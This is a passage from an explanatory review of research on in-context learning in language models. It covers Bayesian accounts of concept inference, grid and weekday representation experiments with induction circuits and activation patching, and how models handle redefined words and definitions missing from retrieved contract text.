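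Now take the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". No normal biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt as a whole is unlikely text on any concept. But it is much less unlikely if the concept is a biography than if it is, say, a recipe, and each further example widens the gap. If θ* is the right concept and θ a rival, the evidence in n examples multiplies the rival's weight, relative to the right one, by

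exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

If rₙ settles at −0.5, ten examples multiply the rival's relative weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept outweighs its rivals given enough examples, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. They also showed that longer examples reduce errors, so the input text is evidence too. Min and colleagues similarly found that unrelated example texts substantially worsen performance even when the layout stays the same.

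The proof relies on strong assumptions. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that produce each word from an unseen state and then move to another state, and the task in the prompt must be among the concepts in that text. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, in-context learning appeared. But ordinary text is far messier, and a model may well be given prompts whose task its training text never contained.

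*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, turns the idea into a formula that researchers can fit to real models. It considers only two concepts at a time. In the swapped-label task, let c be the swapped meaning and c′ the ordinary one. Bayes' rule then says that

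log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log posterior odds, which measure how strongly the model favours the swapped meaning after reading the prompt. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which measure how strongly it favoured that meaning before reading the prompt. The last term is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the swapped meaning predicts the demonstrations.

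Suppose the prior odds of the swapped meaning are 1 to 99 and each swapped demonstration triples them. After n such demonstrations the odds are 3ⁿ to 99, so the probability of the swapped meaning is 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 99).

| Swapped demonstrations | Odds | Probability of the swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 6,561 to 99 | 0.99 |

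Every demonstration adds the same amount to the log odds, but the probability hardly changes at first, then rises steeply and levels off near 1. A model that shows little change after two demonstrations may therefore switch after five. The final "cat" label in Liu's experiment could be an extreme case, because a single "dog" among the demonstrations is strong evidence against the rule "always answer cat".

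Among 16 random labels, about eight will be correct and eight swapped. The swapped labels multiply the odds of the swapped meaning by 3⁸ and the correct ones divide them by 3⁸, so the odds return to 1 to 99 and the ordinary meaning remains much more likely. A model could therefore use every label as evidence and still appear to ignore them. The labels could also have nothing to do with the text. If each meaning gives its own label a probability of 0.75 and the other label 0.25, eight correct and eight swapped labels favour this third possibility over the ordinary meaning by a factor of about ten. That would be too little to matter if prompts with meaningless labels were rare enough in training.

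The scheme also clarifies what Si and colleagues measured. When two rules fit all the demonstrations equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the answers reflect only the prior odds. If we treat shares of answers as rough probabilities, text-davinci-002 began with odds of about 12 to 1 for sentiment over topic, and eight demonstrations that contradicted sentiment changed them to about 1 to 142, a factor of roughly 1,700. For sentiment over punctuation, the odds began at about 110 to 1, and eight contradicting demonstrations only lowered them to 49 to 1, a factor of a little over two. The scheme can explain this difference after the fact, by saying that the model had hardly any concept of labelling by punctuation for the evidence to support, but it would not have predicted it.

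### How well the formula fits

Real models don't add the same amount for every demonstration. Earlier work on prompts with many demonstrations found that each new one contributes less than the last, so Bigelow and colleagues replaced the number of demonstrations N with N raised to a power below one:

log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how fast the returns diminish. With α = 0 the formula gives the table above. With α = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the probability would pass one half at the eighteenth demonstration instead of the fifth. The correction for diminishing returns is based on observed behaviour. Bayes' rule would give equal weight to independent, equally informative demonstrations, so the best-fitting model is not an ideal Bayesian in this respect.

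Bigelow and colleagues' formula also has a term for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal numbers while it runs. Maczan used this method to bring back disclaimers. Steering with strength m adds a · m to the log odds, regardless of how many demonstrations the prompt contains. On this account, steering changes the prior, while demonstrations supply evidence.

Their swapped-label task used short sentences from financial news, from the same collection that gave Min and colleagues their largest drop. The demonstrations permuted the meanings of three labels, positive, neutral and negative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to follow the new labels, but needed substantially more demonstrations than in the study's other tasks. The same model was near chance after eight demonstrations in Krishna Kumar's test. The tasks differ, but this result makes it more likely that the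 model had not reached its limit in that test and needed more demonstrations.

On this task, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. The main experiments used five sets of yes/no questions, with demonstrations that gave the answers of a particular personality. The average correlation across them was 0.98. Most of the models were fairly small. On the personality questions, the correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, also reached 0.98 and switched after only a few demonstrations.

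These correlations are impressive, but the test was not very demanding. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula with four adjustable numbers to the data from some steering strengths, then tested it on the rest. Behaviour at one steering strength is usually close to behaviour at the next, so other S-shaped curves might do nearly as well. A harder test would be to estimate the numbers on one task and use them to predict the curve for another. The fit was also weaker, at 0.87, for personality traits that the model already tended to express.

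### What "belief in a concept" might name

Bigelow and colleagues call the probability p(c | x) the model's belief in a concept. The term could refer to a quantity inside the model that tracks the odds and determines the answer. It could also refer to a summary of the model's behaviour, as a demand curve summarises shoppers' behaviour without any shopper having a curve in mind.

Steering is the best evidence that something in a model's layers affects which concept wins. Adding a vector in one layer, or a few, shifted the switching point by about the amount the formula predicts. But the shift might have a simpler explanation, because the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities makes the log odds between two answers equal to the difference between their scores. Anything that adds to one score therefore adds to the log odds, whether or not the model is weighing concepts. Steering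 also had no clear effect in at least one other model, and very strong steering pushed answers back to chance.

Other findings count against a literal reading. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual responses. An average probability of 0.45 might mean that the model is undecided on every prompt, or that it is nearly certain of the swapped meaning on 45% of them and of the ordinary meaning on the rest. Krishna Kumar also cites work showing that in-context learning violates consistency conditions that any Bayesian learner would meet.

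Liu looked inside models given eight identical labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, reading an answer off the middle layers gave the correct animal nearly every time, even when all the demonstrations had the label "cat". The later layers replaced it, and the final answer was always wrong. In another small model, Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention output at three layers with the output from a matching prompt that had correct labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 that the correct labels produced. So the right answer was present in these models before the demonstrated labels overrode it. This doesn't obviously fit the idea of a single belief that each demonstration gradually revises, but it doesn't rule that idea out, since the later layers may be where the evidence about the task takes effect.

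Liu argues that the Bayesian account fails. When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, four models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu reasons that varied nonsense gives a Bayesian learner no evidence about the task, so the learner should go back to sensible answers such as "dog". But nonsense labels are evidence of a task in which the answers are nonsense words, and a learner that allowed for such tasks would behave much as these models did. Liu accepts a similar point about identical labels, which are good evidence of a task where the answer never changes.

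This reply defends the account, but if supporters can add a suitable concept after each surprising result, the account can describe almost any behaviour and predicts very little. It would predict more if researchers could list a model's concepts and their prior odds before running the test. To show that belief in a concept is a mechanism, they would also need to find a quantity inside the model that grows with each demonstration in line with the formula, and show that changing it changes the answer. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model would update its belief in this way.

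## Familiar words given new relations

A prompt can also give ordinary words new relations to one another. In most text, "Monday" comes before "Tuesday", and "apple" is more closely related to "orange" than to "sand". If a prompt arranges these words differently, a model's output might follow the new arrangement while its representations of the words stay the same, or the representations might change too.

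A word's vector should change somewhat with context, because attention adds information from the surrounding text to it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured this change in 23 base models by comparing each word's vector in a neutral sentence with its vector in sentences about, for example, its category or the feelings it evokes. The direction and size of the change differed from word to word, and the directions varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones. These sentences only brought out different aspects of a word's ordinary meaning, and it is less obvious that a word's vector can also take on relations that the training text never contained.

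### Words on a grid

To test this, Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a random walk, which moves at each step to a neighbouring word above, below, left or right. A walk might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model received only the walk. In another version, they arranged the words in a ring and gave the model a list of random pairs of neighbours.

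The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with 8 billion weights. Park and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each word over the latest 50 tokens. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these averages varied most, and plotted the words along them. After enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In the ring version, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

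The researchers measured rule-following accuracy by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to all permitted next words. Suppose part of the arrangement is a chain, apple–car–bird–water, and the walk has just reached "car". If the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 and "bird" 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8. As the context grew, accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, as the Bayesian account would also predict. With larger grids, the fast rise began only after more context.

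Park and colleagues also needed a number for how well the vectors matched the grid. They used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. For example, suppose each word in the chain apple–car–bird has a single number instead of a long vector. If the numbers are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is (0 − 5)² + (5 − 1)² = 41. If they are 0, 1 and 2, it is 1 + 1 = 2. (Park and colleagues' formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles every total.)

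Energy would also be zero if every word had the same vector, but identical vectors contain no information about the grid. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after rescaling the vectors to a fixed spread, and got similar but noisier results. In the main experiment, energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model learns the structure first and can then make valid predictions.

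As a preliminary causal test, they took the vector for the last word in the walk and changed only its coordinates along the leading components, to match those of a different word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new word 57% of the time when they changed two components and 68% when they changed three, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. These components therefore affect the prediction but don't fully determine it.

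### Copying from the walk

A model could do well on this task without any map of the grid. Every step in the walk goes to a neighbour, so a word that followed "apple" earlier is always a valid word to follow "apple" now. Park and colleagues considered a copier that succeeds whenever the current word has already appeared. If the context consists of l random draws from n words, the chance of this is

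p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 50 words, p is 64% after 50 draws and 87% after 100. Llama's accuracy followed neither this curve nor a similar one for a copier that needs two earlier appearances. On hexagonal grids, its accuracy was generally lower than both curves. This mismatch rules out a copier that works perfectly after one or two examples, but a real model might copy imperfectly and improve with repetition.

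In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) looked for the copying mechanism. Each layer of a model has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. Some, called previous-token heads, add information about the preceding word to each position. Others, called induction heads, use that information to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, and make those words more likely to come next. The two types together form an induction circuit.

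Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, normally reached about 90% accuracy on the grid. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut this to about 40%, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30%. Switching off 32 other heads only lowered it to about 85%, so most of the model's success on this task seems to depend on copying.

The same circuit could explain the grid in the plots. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so previous-token heads mix each word's vector with a neighbour's. The vector for "apple", averaged over many appearances, becomes a mixture of "apple" and all its neighbours. Arditi started with 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours on the grid. After one round, a plot of the vectors showed a clear grid. In Llama, switching off the induction heads left the grid in the plot intact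 even though accuracy collapsed. Arditi therefore suggests that the grid is a by-product of copying and not something the model uses.

Arditi acknowledges that previous-token heads work from the start of the walk, so they don't by themselves explain why the grid only becomes clear much later. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller theory. If attention in every layer averages over related words, the vectors of neighbours become more alike from layer to layer, and a longer context makes each average more reliable. Their theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. However, it assumes the pattern of attention rather than explaining it, and they report that their assumptions account for just over 70% of the attention connections in real models.

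Some evidence also suggests that the grid is more than a by-product. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, deleted the three directions that best captured the grid from Llama's vectors. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and deleting the grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how the copying heads work. But the deleted directions also help tell the 16 words apart, so losing the grid may not be the only reason accuracy fell.

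Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying and inference about the structure work together. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words. With an even mixture, plots of Llama's vectors showed the two structures in separate directions. They think simple copying would have blended the two into one. Their energy measure gives less support. A better match should have lowered it, but in the ring experiment it rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828.

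They also replaced the model's internal state at the last word of one walk with its state from a walk on the other structure. Doing this in late layers made the model more likely to predict neighbours from the other structure, including pairs that had never appeared in the first walk. But those pairs had very probably appeared in the long walk that the inserted state came from, so copying during that walk could have produced the same effect.

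### Scrambled weekdays

Unlike the words on the grid, the days of the week had strong relations to one another before the experiment, and earlier work had found that models represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a random order and gave Llama pairs of neighbours from that ring.

The model's predictions followed the normal week at first, but soon stopped doing so and shifted to the new order with more examples. The representations changed less. The normal ring remained in the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model therefore encoded both orders at once, and the normal order still accounted for more of the variation between the vectors after it no longer determined the output.

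A stated rule seems to have a stronger effect. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the calendar had been redefined, listed the days in a scrambled order that wrapped round at the end, and said that the normal order didn't apply. They gave no examples of the new order in use before asking a question such as "What is 1 step after Monday?". They recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt and averaged over many questions about the same day to get one vector for each day.

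They compared these vectors with the two orders by a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. It starts with a table of how different the vectors are for each pair of days. The difference is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, after subtracting the average of all seven. A second table gives the number of steps between the same two days in a proposed order, going the shorter way round:

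Tᵢⱼ = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|), where i and j are the days' positions in that order

The score is the rank correlation between the two tables over all 21 pairs of days. A score of 1 means the tables rank the pairs identically, and a score near 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

For example, suppose the new order is Wednesday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. Monday is now one step from Friday and three steps from Tuesday, the reverse of their distances in a normal week. If the vector for Monday is close to Friday's and far from Tuesday's, these pairs raise the score for the new order and lower the score for the normal one.

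In Gemma-31B, the score averaged +0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the normal one across ten scrambled orders. Months and clock hours gave similar results. The method compares whole vectors, so a high score means the new order dominates the differences between them. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the new ring was present but the normal one dominated.

David and Fomin tested whether the model arranged the days this way only because the question was about their order. They used prompts that simply mentioned a day or contained a short story, and the new order still scored higher than the normal one in Gemma-31B, by 0.52 and 0.46.

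They also showed that a rule can change the kind of structure, not just the order. They arranged the same seven days in a family tree, in which one day was the parent of two others, each of which had two children. Gemma-31B's vectors no longer formed a ring but grouped the days by generation, with a score of +0.67. Qwen-27B gave almost the same result. A model that only swapped the labels on a stored ring could not have produced this grouping. In a similar test with unrelated nouns, however, parents and children had the most distant vectors, so the vectors showed the levels of the tree better than its branches.

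### Why the two weekday results differ

David and Fomin suggest two reasons why the new order dominated in their experiment but not in Park and colleagues'. One is that a rule gives the whole order at once and excludes the normal one, while pairs of neighbours give evidence for it bit by bit. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving their own models examples instead of the rule.

The other reason is where David and Fomin read the vectors, and they have direct evidence for it. Park and colleagues read them at the day words. When David and Fomin did the same in Gemma-31B, they found the normal order, even though the day word came after the rule. The new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. So the results of the two experiments partly agree. In both, the vectors at the day words mainly kept their usual arrangement, and the rule had its largest effect on the model's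 state just before it answered.

The choice of model may matter too. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, used in Park and colleagues' main experiment, picked up a new ring from pairs of neighbours. David and Fomin tested an instruction-trained version of the same model, and it scored only 0.08 for the new order, so rules are not simply more effective than examples.

### Swapping one day for another

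Like high probe accuracy, a high similarity score doesn't show that a model uses what it encodes. To test whether it does, David and Fomin used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the same part from another run.

In the example order above, Friday follows Monday and Saturday follows Thursday. Suppose the model has to give the day one step after Monday. During processing, the experimenter replaces the vector at "Monday" with a vector for "Thursday" taken from a prompt with the same rule. If the model outputs "Saturday", it has read Thursday from the inserted vector and applied the new order. If it outputs "Friday", either the replacement had no effect or the model applied the normal week to Thursday. Because a single pair can leave this ambiguity, David and Fomin tested all 42 ordered pairs of days under each of two scrambled orders.

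In Gemma-31B, every answer was the day that followed the inserted one in the new order. When the prompt used the normal week, the same kind of swap always produced the day that followed the inserted one in the normal week. Answers that fit the other order appeared only at the chance rate of about 14%. Inserting a random vector of the same size had no effect beyond chance.

The table gives the similarity scores for weekdays and the patching results for seven models. The patching figures come from whichever layer worked best.

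| Model | Score for new order | Score for normal order | Patching under new order | Patching under normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 | 73% | 100% |

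Only the three largest models gave clean results under both orders. In some of the others, patching worked only in early layers, where overwriting a vector is much like changing the word in the prompt. In the rest, it worked properly under only one of the orders. David and Fomin conclude that small models can form a rough version of the new structure, but only larger models can use it cleanly.

Qwen-9B's vectors mostly kept the normal ring, yet after patching, the model gave the right answer under the new order 89% of the time. The prompt lists the days in their new order, so a model could find "Thursday" in the list and copy the next item, much as an induction circuit would, without needing a ring. David and Fomin rule out a fixed table stored in the weights, because the answers change with the context, but patching a day's vector doesn't rule out that the model looks up the answer in the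 prompt. They acknowledge that their test shows that the model uses the day's identity, but not which directions in the vectors carry the order.

Results on longer questions also suggest that models don't simply read answers off a finished map. When Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B had to reply immediately to questions about one to six steps, they got 57% and 44% right. Accuracy was perfect for one step but fell for longer distances. When the prompt made the models write out each step, they got 100% and 99%.

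### Encoding a structure without using it

Lepori and colleagues tested more directly whether models can use what they encode. They repeated the random walks on lines and grids of 16 or 25 words with four open instruction-trained models (three versions of Gemma 3, and OLMo-2-13B). As in the original experiment, the models' vectors generally came to match the structure of the line or grid.

The first task was still to predict the next word. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, so a few formatting tokens from the chat template came between the walk and the answer. The models did well in the first condition and poorly in the second. Their vectors matched the structure about equally well in both, if anything slightly better in the second,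 so the models had encoded the structure but made little use of it after the short delay. Longer walks didn't help.

In the second task, called adaptive world modelling, demonstrations followed the walk. They paired each word with the word one or two steps further down the grid or along the line. The 25-word grid also had a rule of two steps down and one across. The model then had to apply the rule to another word. No walk contains a direct move of two steps, so the model can't solve the two-step version by copying.

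For the one-step rule, a model could guess among the neighbours it had seen. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word. The first of these has only one neighbour and the other 14 have two, so guessing succeeds (1 + 14 × ½)/15 = 53.3% of the time. It succeeds 52.1% of the time on the 25-word line, 33.3% on the 16-word grid and 31.2% on the 25-word grid.

The models did badly overall. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules with 16 words. Even that may overstate what they understood, because in the two-step version the six demonstrations and the question together used 13 of the 16 words, and guessing among the other three would give 33%.

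Accuracy was much higher when Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of each word instead of giving a walk, and some models got more than 75% right on the 16-word grid, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The words' vectors matched the grid well during the walk, but much less well when the words appeared again in the demonstrations. The model seems not to have carried the structure over to the part of the prompt where it was needed.

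Lepori and colleagues also gave the task to four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models got nearly everything right with the coordinates listed. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size, but the scoring didn't require them to put the words in the right places. Telling the models the size of the grid and the kind of rule helped, but not enough for perfect scores. Cutting the reasoning short lowered Pro's accuracy but sometimes greatly improved Flash's.

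### How worked examples change the result

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved the accuracy of nine models from seven families on the two-step task by adding complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk, rule and answer. The examples used the same kind of grid but with the words in different places, so the model could not copy the answer from them.

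Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar idea without success. They presented the task three times, with the words in the same places each time. Matsutani and colleagues used up to 32 examples and changed the arrangement in each. They found gains even when the examples used a different kind of grid from the question.

The worked examples hardly changed how well the models encoded the grid. A probe could identify neighbouring words about equally well with and without the examples, and the normalised energy stayed about the same. But the information moved to different directions in the vectors, so a probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. Erasing the grid information did more harm when the prompt contained examples, even after allowing for the harm from erasing random directions. This is good evidence that the examples made the models use the grid more. As Matsutani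 and colleagues say, part of the gain may have come from shortcuts, such as ruling out words that had already served as answers.

### Whether the results conflict

David and Fomin found that models used the new order, while Lepori and colleagues found that models often couldn't use a new structure. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences between the tasks. David and Fomin's prompt stated the order, and the one-step answer was the next item in a list. Lepori and colleagues' models had to infer a grid from a walk, work out a rule from demonstrations and then combine the two. Those models did much better when the prompt described the grid explicitly, and David and Fomin's models became less accurate when asked for more than one step without written reasoning. The models also differed, and David and Fomin's cleanest results came from a newer and slightly larger Gemma than any that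 Lepori and colleagues tested.

The word "use" also has different meanings. Lepori and colleagues looked for flexible use, in which a representation helps cause responses in contexts unlike the one that produced it. Patching shows that the day's identity and the stated order affect the answer to the question the rule was written for, but not that the model could use the same order for an unfamiliar task. A model can therefore pass the patching test and still fail adaptive world modelling.

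The distinction also applies to the strawberry tablet. A model might answer "What is strawberry?" correctly by copying from the launch notice but fail to infer that a strawberry needs charging. Researchers would have to ask questions whose answers aren't stated in the notice to find out whether the model can use the new meaning flexibly.

Results from random walks may not carry over to every prompt of this kind. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary text and grid walks changed the geometry of Gemma 2 models' representations in a similar way, but tasks with demonstrations did not show the same pattern. The paper attributes this difference to models having no single mechanism for handling all kinds of context.

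## Words redefined by instruction, and definitions left out

David and Fomin's prompts redefined a whole calendar, but most definitions change a single word. A contract, for example, defines "Products" once, and readers apply that meaning in every later clause. Early language models often failed to apply such definitions, and the larger ones failed more often. The best models of 2026 almost always apply a definition that the prompt contains, but they still make mistakes when the prompt leaves it out.

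### When larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of the eleven winning tasks, with 1,244 items, tested redefinition. A typical prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "4" and "3". Human annotators chose the intended answer every time on a sample of the items.

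In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all beat chance, but in more than half the series the largest did no better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. In Bayesian terms, larger models have higher prior odds for the ordinary meaning of "π".

Differences in the prompts may explain why this result seems to clash with Wei and colleagues' finding that only large models followed swapped labels. Their prompts demonstrated the swap, whereas the redefinition prompts stated the new meaning once and never showed it in use. Demonstrations do seem to matter. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that with a single demonstration in the prompt, scores on every contest task either stayed flat or recovered in the largest models. Without one, redefinition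 was the only remaining task whose scores got worse with size in every model family tested, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, tried harder versions on 19 models. They redefined common units of measure and 15 constants, including π, the speed of light and zero. Some prompts gave a constant a new number (π is −10), and others swapped one constant for another (π is Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics). The questions ranged from the first digit of the constant to problems with several steps. A reply counted as "anchored" if it gave the answer that would have been right without the redefinition.

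The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3 models on the hardest swaps and the hardest questions.

| Model | Right without redefinition (written answers) | Anchored (written answers) | Anchored (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 80% | 33% | 73% |
| Llama 405B | 73% | 53% | 93% |

Each figure comes from only 15 questions, one per constant. A small model also has fewer chances to anchor, because it can repeat the ordinary answer only if it could produce that answer in the first place. This doesn't explain the whole trend, since the anchoring rate for written answers still rises from 38% to 42% to 73% when we divide it by the share that each model originally got right. Asking models to reason step by step didn't prevent anchoring, and the extended thinking mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced it only slightly.

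### Changing a word without changing the world

Some of the anchored answers may be correct. One of the hardest questions redefines π as Planck's constant and asks for the Earth's surface area. Redefining the symbol doesn't change the size of the Earth, so the area is still about 510 million square kilometres, and the formula 4πr² would need a different symbol in place of π. Stringli and colleagues expected the model to put the new value of π into the formula, which gives the Earth roughly the surface area of an atom.

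Most of the hardest questions, like this one, don't mention the redefined constant. The scoring makes sense if the prompt describes an imaginary world with different constants, but "redefine" more naturally means changing what a word stands for. A model that gives the usual answer may therefore have taken the instruction more literally than intended.

This objection doesn't apply to the easiest questions, which usually name the constant. On those, Llama 405B never anchored when the prompt assigned a negative or otherwise unrealistic number. But when the prompt swapped constants of very different sizes, it anchored on 47% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 13% for the 8B model. So the models did have some difficulty with redefinition, but the most striking figures probably exaggerate it.

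The best models now have little trouble with the original contest items, which are simpler. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, reran all 1,244. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the definitions had changed their answers.

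### One sentence after a redefinition

A definition may be harder to follow when later text seems to contradict it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested this by placing one sentence between a redefinition and a sentence for the model to complete. They combined 30 common words into 870 ordered pairs and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They explain the design with "mouse" and "letter", which were not among the 30 words, so the probabilities below are averages over the tested pairs.

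Suppose the prompt says to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", and the model then has to continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". The redefinition raises the probability of "letter" from 0% to 59% and lowers that of "mouse" from 18% to 2%. The opposite redefinition has the same effect on "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the", where "mouse" rises to 59% and "letter" falls to 2%.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then inserted either an ordinary sentence, "The mouse eats crumbs", or an odd one, "The letter eats crumbs". These sentences had little effect without a redefinition. Combined with one, they produced four conditions:

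- Reinforcing: the prompt says to read "letter" as "mouse", and the next sentence is "The letter eats crumbs". The sentence uses "letter" for the animal, as the redefinition suggests, and the model's preference for "letter" hardly changes.
- Contradicting: the prompt says to read "mouse" as "letter", but the next sentence is "The letter eats crumbs", which implies the opposite substitution. The model's preference flips from "mouse" to "letter".
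- Competing: the prompt says to read "letter" as "mouse", but in "The mouse eats crumbs" the animal still has its usual name. The preference flips from "letter" back to "mouse".
- Compatible: the prompt says to read "mouse" as "letter", and "The mouse eats crumbs" shows that "mouse" can still have its old meaning. The probability of "mouse" falls, but "letter" doesn't replace it.

They repeated the experiment on 56 pairs with four other wordings of the redefinition. The table gives the changes in percentage points when the redefinition applied "for the rest of this conversation".

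| Condition | Sentence to complete | Change in "mouse" | Change in "letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | The cat chased the tiny gray... | 0 | +15 |
| Contradicting | ...and mailed the... | −36 | +50 |
| Competing | The cat chased the tiny gray... | +34 | −28 |
| Compatible | ...and mailed the... | +5 | +2 |

The large shifts in the contradicting and competing conditions also appeared with the other wordings, but were generally smaller. The drop in the compatible condition was less reliable, since the probability of "mouse" changed by seven points or less under three of the four wordings.

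Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model weighs the stated definition against the one that the sentence implies. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model favours whichever of the two words it saw last. In both reversals, the inserted sentence contains the word that the prompt did not redefine, and that word becomes more likely. In the other two conditions, the sentence repeats the redefined word, which the model already favoured. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the sentences had little effect on their own, but a redefinition might make both words likely enough for repetition to determine which one the model favours. Goworek and Dubossarsky accept that their data can't separate these possibilities.

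Another problem is that the instruction is about how to read a word, while the test measures which word the model writes. One alternative wording told the model to change only its interpretation of the words, not its use of them. With that wording, the probability of "mouse" after "mailed the" still fell by 33 points in the contradicting condition, so it must have been at least 33% before the inserted sentence. The model was therefore quite likely to write the redefined word even though the prompt told it not to, which makes a high probability for a word weak evidence that the model has given it a new meaning.

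It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this one mid-sized model. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) provides some related evidence from tests of several models on translation. When the prompt supplied a new definition of a word, the models used it in 75% of translations. The figure was 86% when the rest of the sentence supported the new definition and 64% when it supported the ordinary meaning. Changing "means" to "may mean" in the definition lowered the overall figure to 57% and increased the influence of the rest of the sentence. This fits the Bayesian picture, in which other evidence has more influence when the definition is weaker.

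### Definitions the model never sees

In all these experiments, the prompt contained the definition. In practice it often doesn't, because many systems search a long document for a few relevant passages and give the model only those. In Wu and Xiao's tests on commercial contracts, the search found the relevant definition for only 29% to 44% of questions.

One of the contracts is a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under that definition, the distributor doesn't have to report a company using a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. Asked whether the distributor must report such a company, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly when it also saw the definition. The clause doesn't repeat the definition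 because whoever wrote it could assume that readers already had it.

The wrong answer is reasonable given the ordinary meaning of "trademarks", and nothing in the reporting clause contradicts it. A check that compares the answer with the passages the model saw would therefore miss the error.

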